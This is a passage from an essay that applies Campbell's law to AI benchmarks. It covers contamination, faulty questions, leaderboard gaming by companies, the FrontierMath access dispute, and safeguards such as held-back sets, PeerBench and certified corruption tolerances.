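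There were a few exceptions. The largest was Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which had an advantage of 16 percentage points on the original wording of GSM8K compared with the typical model.

This is reassuring about rankings, but only for fairly old models and tests. The method can't detect contamination that all the models share equally, so the title's claim that contamination inflates scores rests on other people's work and on the deliberately contaminated models. The newly written questions are better evidence than the paraphrased ones, since *LeakScale* found that leaked facts helped almost as much on reworded questions as on the originals.

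Contamination therefore seems to harm leaderboards, which compare models with each other, less than it harms claims that a model has reached an absolute level, such as human performance.

### Faulty questions

A benchmark can also mislead because its authors made mistakes. This isn't indicator corruption in Campbell's sense, since the mistakes were there before anybody had a reason to exploit them.

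Stanford HAI gives "invalid question rates" ranging from 2 per cent on a mathematics test to 42 per cent on GSM8K, but it appears to have misread counts as percentages. The figures come from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which Truong, Tu and colleagues used a statistical method to pick out 50 suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks, then had reviewers check them. Each question is 2 per cent of such a sample, so the rates of 9, 23 and 31 per cent that Stanford HAI gives for three benchmarks are impossible. The figures make sense as counts, because 42 bad questions out of 50 is 84 per cent, the highest share that Truong and colleagues report. Even when read correctly, the figures cover only the most suspicious questions, so they don't show what share of a whole test is invalid.

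Truong and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5 per cent of all GSM8K questions are invalid. About 30 of the first 100 questions were faulty if the count includes faults in the automatic grading, such as marking "$7.00" wrong because the answer key has "$7".

Such mistakes can change a ranking more than leaks seem to. When another team corrected GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second among the models compared.

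Arena has had faults of this kind too. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, they showed that withdrawing one halfway through, while users' questions were changing, could alter the final ranking.

### Do leaderboards change the work?

Process distortion would mean that researchers or companies do worse work because of benchmarks. One reason to expect this is the norm that researchers justify a new method mainly by beating the best previous score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls this norm the "iron rule", a phrase from *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

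The most direct evidence comes from Sadeghi and colleagues, who interviewed eight computer scientists, most of them doctoral students. They reported that all eight distrusted leaderboards but used them as rough guides. This is hard to interpret because five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. Seven chose models mainly on the recommendation of people they knew.

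All three researchers who worked on language processing said that reviewers expected comparisons with the top models, while those in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no pressure to compete. One participant said that reviewers sometimes asked why a study had not used larger models, which an academic budget could not pay for. But one of the language researchers responded to the competition by looking for problems that leaderboards did not cover, the opposite of what Campbell would predict.

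Sadeghi and colleagues say that eight interviews are too few to generalise from. Pressure also doesn't necessarily harm research, since comparing a new method with the best existing one is often good practice. Benchmarks may improve research overall, and one practitioner in *More than Marketing?* credited them with the field's progress.

The best-known example from product work is Llama 4. In April 2025, Meta's Maverick model rose to second place on Chatbot Arena, which puzzled users because they didn't find it that good. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released. Critics also accused Meta of training on test questions. The company disputed the criticism, according to Stanford HAI.

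This looks like a model tuned to voters' tastes, but it is better evidence of indicator corruption than of process distortion, because people did not receive the tuned version. Tuning would distort the process only if it made companies' released models worse at something users need. The training experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* comes closest to testing this. Scores on MMLU fell only slightly, and they fell further with 30 per cent Arena data than with 70 per cent.

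### Evidence that the scores track ability

If competition had badly corrupted a benchmark, models that had climbed its leaderboard should lose their lead on a new version of the same test. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues tested this by building a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had competed for years. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could.

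Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same, and each improvement on the old test went with a larger improvement on the new one. The researchers attributed the fall mainly to slightly harder images and found little sign that years of competition had produced false gains. Xiao and Cheng's result with newly written questions is a recent counterpart for language models.

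Success on new problems is stronger evidence that rising scores are not mainly an artefact. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, so models can't have memorised the answers. Stanford HAI reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points in 2025, enough for a gold medal, up from 28 points and a silver in 2024. It worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit.

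Scores also rose quickly outside mathematics. On OSWorld, which tests whether AI systems can carry out tasks on a computer, accuracy rose from roughly 12 per cent to 66.3 per cent, within 6 percentage points of human performance. The Olympiad result concerns only mathematics, so it isn't evidence that a rise like this reflects real improvement. Contamination could account for part of a gain on a fixed set of tasks.

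People can read too much into even an accurate score. Stanford HAI compares the Olympiad gold with results on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, on which the best model was right 50.1 per cent of the time and humans 90.1 per cent. The contrast suggests that the mathematics result is a poor guide to what else a model can do, not that anyone inflated it.

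## What would Campbell's own remedies mean for benchmark design?

Campbell wanted to keep using indicators and to protect them. His papers of 1969, 1971 and 1976 contain about half a dozen remedies, and most have some counterpart in AI evaluation. The remedies mainly guard against corruption of the indicators and do less to prevent distortion of the processes they measure.

### Outside evaluators

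In 1976 Campbell urged researchers to study how people had uncovered corruption and to build the features that had helped them into new programmes. An outside evaluator had exposed the teaching of answers in Texarkana, and in a later experiment in Seattle the teachers' union acted as watchdog. The union was hardly neutral, since it might lose work to contractors, but that gave it a reason to look closely. Rival companies can act as watchdogs in AI, as Cohere's researchers did when they helped to write *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Campbell had also suggested in 1971 that two agencies each carry out half of a survey, so that agreement between them would verify the result.

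Independent testers now do something similar by rerunning benchmarks to check developers' published scores. Epoch AI, a research group, did this for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found no significant difference for any of the top models it checked. For example, OpenAI had reported 85.7 per cent for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5. This is good evidence against gross exaggeration, though Epoch's margin of error could hide a gap of a few points. Rerunning a benchmark does not test for contamination, because a model that has memorised the questions will do just as well when somebody else asks them.

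New questions deal with that problem. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a recurring test of AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems and 24 hours, with no human help. Thirty experts graded the anonymised solutions, and First Proof then published the problems, solutions, referees' reports and logs. The top system solved nine problems, two more than in the previous batch. But each batch has only ten problems, so the rise could mean that the new ones were easier.

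### Who could see FrontierMath?

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark is a collection of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished. OpenAI paid for it, and Epoch then used it to test models from OpenAI and other developers.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns FrontierMath's 300 core problems. OpenAI could see all the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as the funder, and did not have it when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement, and Epoch accepted that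 it should have told them more.

In an online discussion, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's side described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. "Get that agreement in writing," one commenter replied. Even a written promise would be hard for outsiders to check, whereas a held-back set gives them something to measure. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the division as it stood in 2026, along with the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro on each part:

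| | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 |

If access had helped, the model should have done better in the left-hand column. It did so only on the easier tiers, and Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, had solved eight Tier 4 problems, five of which Epoch had held back, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

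This is mildly reassuring, but the held-back sets are small. On the easier tiers, a rough 95 per cent interval for the advantage is −5 to +25 percentage points, so a substantial benefit remains possible. OpenAI also had the text of the 53 held-back problems in those tiers, and could in principle have worked out the answers itself.

Plain mistakes turned out to be a bigger problem. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that, after human review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350. The GPT-5.4 scores above predate these corrections. Secrecy probably made the errors harder to find, since most mathematicians who might have spotted them could not read the problems.

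Epoch does fairly well by Campbell's standard that statistics should be able to embarrass their publishers. It published its own error rate, and when xAI paid it to test Grok 4, it signed no confidentiality agreement and reported a score of 2 per cent on Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, technical failures affected 8 of the 48 problems in that run. Epoch has also changed how it sells access. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems, it now offers the programs that check solutions to anyone for a fee, on uniform terms and with no exclusive deals. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch now has a benchmark auditing initiative too.

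Campbell wanted researchers to study indicators for their resistance to distortion. Of the ones he named, the cost-of-living index is a better model than the census, because politicians had barely used the census and so had hardly tested its resistance. Benchmark designers can likewise learn more from ImageNet, whose rankings held up after years of competition, than from an undistorted benchmark that nobody cared about.

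### Voter lists, poll watchers and recounts

Campbell's most detailed model was the election, whose protections he listed in 1971: a register of eligible voters, a signed record of who voted, poll watchers from rival parties, and public records that allow a recount. He judged them "probably adequate, if vigorously implemented". The protections failed when officials left dead people on the register, or when all the poll watchers secretly belonged to one political machine. He doubted that more precautions would help.

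In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose a similar system for AI, modelled on supervised school examinations. In their prototype, PeerBench, contributors and reviewers register with verifiable credentials. In the full design, they also put down a deposit, which they lose for misconduct. A contributor writes a secret test and files a digital fingerprint of it, so that any later change can be detected. The registered models take the test, and at least three randomly assigned reviewers rate its quality. Their ratings affect how much the test counts. PeerBench then retires the test and publishes it with the models' answers, so that anybody can check the scores.

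Timing is the hardest part. The fairest arrangement would be to write the questions before a model's release, give them to every model at once and never use them again. Wohnig and colleagues concede that this is "extremely demanding" for test writers and makes models from different rounds hard to compare, so their prototype scores new models on request. A company may already have seen some of the questions when PeerBench tested one of its earlier models, and the new model's score becomes fair only after PeerBench retires those questions.

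The reviewers also need oversight. PeerBench rates them by how closely their scores correlate with the consensus, and they can see one another's reviews of the same test. A reviewer who wants a good reputation could copy the others. The reputation score would then measure conformity and the reviewing would get worse, so the safeguard would suffer both of the effects Campbell's law predicts.

Campbell thought elections were much worse at giving the public a say in what goes on the ballot. Benchmarks have the same gap, because secret questions and honest counting don't stop researchers from neglecting whatever the questions leave out. PeerBench should help by letting many people contribute tests. But every test needs an automatic scoring program, so few tests are likely to cover work that only a person can judge.

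### Recording every attempt

Campbell's "experimenting society" would open its records to audits and reanalysis by critics. For AI, those records need to include the failures. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI's mathematical discoveries: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They chose 68 unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős, gave five AI systems the same budget of $300 per problem, and reported every result. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and the other four systems solved none. Both solutions are real achievements, but reporting only them would have hidden the success rate.

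A leaderboard can apply the same rule by publishing a score for every variant that a company submits, which would remove most of the advantage that *The Leaderboard Illusion* described. But if the questions are public, a company can test a thousand versions on its own computers, where the leaderboard can't record the results, and submit only the best one.

### How many bad records can a ranking survive?

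Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, propose that leaderboards publish a tolerance with each ranking. The claim "model A beats model B" would become "model A beats model B unless more than a stated number of records are corrupt." A record is one vote between the two models, or one test question on which they are compared.

The method uses an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets on A at every record. Suppose each win multiplies her money by 1.1 and each loss by 0.9. If A is no better than B and the records are honest, she has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching $20. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence that A is better than B.

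Now suppose A wins 600 of 1,000 votes. The gambler ends with 1.1⁶⁰⁰ × 0.9⁴⁰⁰, or about $3.4 million, which is 170,000 times what she needed. A forged vote can multiply her money by at most 1.1, so the claim would still hold if up to 126 votes were forged. Changing a real loss into a win has about twice the effect, because it replaces 0.9 with 1.1, so the claim would hold with only up to 60 altered votes. If A had won just 510 votes, the gambler would have lost money, and the leaderboard would include no claim.

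Khosravi and Huo combine bets of 14 sizes to handle both wide and narrow leads. They prove that the guarantee holds even if attackers see the published tolerances and cast all their votes at once. When they replayed real Arena votes with a few hundred rigged ones, standard confidence intervals supported false orderings and theirs rarely did. The order of clearly separated models on Arena held up against about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes.

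Their results were much weaker for five frontier benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, science, following instructions, mathematics and programming. When they made claims about all pairs of models at once, they could not certify the order of the top two on any of the five. No claim about the top five models held with more than seven contaminated questions.

A little corruption could account for the lead, and a leak can easily expose more than seven questions. This doesn't show that the leading scores are corrupt or that the published order is wrong. The method can't determine how many records are bad. It also counts a real user's vote for a flattering answer as genuine, so it doesn't protect against models tuned to voters' tastes.

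It does penalize secret variants. With bets of the size above, a company that publishes the best of 27 variants needs extra evidence equal to about 35 forged votes. The leaderboard's operators need to know the number of variants to make this correction, which is a good reason to make companies register them in advance.

### Several imperfect measures

Campbell repeatedly recommended using several indicators and acknowledging that all of them are imperfect. In 1976 he added that V. F. Ridgway, who wrote about the harmful effects of performance measures in 1956, doubted this would help.

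Both may be right, depending on what happens to the rewards. Take the earlier worker with 100 units of effort, but suppose the job now has four equally valuable qualities. The worker gives each quality a weight of 1, and a full reward for a measured quality adds another 1. The table shows how much of the work's total value is lost compared with an even split:

| Qualities measured | Full reward for each | One reward shared equally |
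|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

Adding a second measure with its own full reward barely helps, because the worker neglects the two unmeasured qualities even more. Splitting the original reward between the two measures cuts the loss by about two thirds. Campbell's remedy therefore works much better against process distortion if it also lowers the reward for each measure.

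Wohnig and colleagues would report separate scores for subjects such as mathematics and coding. That is sensible, but readers and advertisers can still combine the scores into one ranking, which becomes the single target again. Several benchmarks can also miss the same thing, and then no way of dividing rewards among them will encourage work on it.

Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* gives similar advice in more general terms. He recommends first finding measures closer to the real goal, then making them harder to exploit through secrecy, randomisation, diversification and deciding some details of the measure afterwards. Drilling 20 answers from a fixed 100-question test raised the earlier pupil's expected score by eight points. If the examiner draws the 100 questions at random from a pool of 1,000, the same drilling raises it by only 0.8 points, but somebody has to write 1,000 good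 questions. The drawback of deciding details afterwards is that developers can't aim at a standard they haven't seen, even a good one.

### Judging programmes and not people

In 1969 Campbell called for a moratorium on research that rated particular administrators, predicting that they would sabotage any measurement system that threatened them. He later extended the moratorium to research that rated individual pupils and welfare recipients. He thought the moratorium was morally right, but admitted that he also recommended it out of cowardice.

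AI leaderboards do almost the opposite, because they rank named companies' products. Comparing methods while keeping the model fixed comes closest to judging a programme. In the October test, First Proof ran GPT-6 Astra alone, and it solved 7 problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a software system that organises Astra's work, solved 9 for $1,888. Other teams can learn from that comparison whichever company they favour.

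This remedy suits research much better than purchasing or regulation. A hospital choosing a model needs to know which product is better, and a safety tester has to judge the particular system a company plans to release. In both cases, a bad result would threaten the company that makes the model, so that company will always have a reason to interfere.

### Can safeguards last?

A sceptic can reply that people will eventually game any number, even a safeguarded one, if the stakes are high enough. Campbell's comparison of Chicago's votes and census seems to support this, but it can't show how bad the votes would have been without safeguards, and Campbell himself blamed poor enforcement.

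The better evidence comes from Chicago's schools, where cheating rose after the city attached penalties to scores, but mainly in the classes most at risk. If the damage depends on the stakes, lowering the stakes should slow the damage, as sharing the reward did in the table. But a benchmark's designer seldom controls the stakes, because customers, investors and journalists decide how much a score matters.

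Designers have some influence. They can report close scores as ties, so that a slightly inflated score usually brings no advantage, and they can refuse to publish an overall winner. They can also replace a test, which is much easier than replacing an election, so its safeguards have to last only while it is in use. For FrontierMath's Tier 4, that was 14 months. When the tier appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. The Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 per cent and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

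Sceptics are therefore probably right about any one benchmark in the long run, but a benchmark may not need to stay useful for that long. Replacing benchmarks does less to reduce process distortion if each new test covers the same kinds of task as the last.

### A worked choice

Suppose an accountants' association wants to compare AI systems that do bookkeeping for small firms. It could publish 100 practice tasks with answers and keep 200 other tasks private for each half-yearly round. Fifty of the private tasks would carry over from the previous round, so that scores stay comparable, and 150 would be new.

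The association sells no AI, so it is a reasonable choice to run the test. Every developer would pay the same fee and get the same access. The systems would run on the association's own computers without an internet connection, so that developers never receive the private tasks. Before each round, accountants chosen by rival developers would check the tasks for errors under a confidentiality agreement. A similar check might have caught many of FrontierMath's mistakes sooner. The accountants could leak tasks, so each should see only a portion.

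Afterwards the association would publish the score and cost of every version submitted, and the tasks it won't use again. With 200 tasks and scores near 80 per cent, the margin of error on the difference between two systems is about 8 points, or somewhat less if they tend to fail on the same tasks. The association would report any smaller difference as a tie, and give a corruption tolerance with any lead it announced. Once a year, accountants would review a sample of real books kept by the systems, with no ranking or prize, to look for problems that the tasks miss.

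It should retire a task as soon as there is good reason to think the task has leaked. It should retire the whole benchmark when scores no longer distinguish the best systems, or when scores keep rising while the yearly review finds no improvement in the books.
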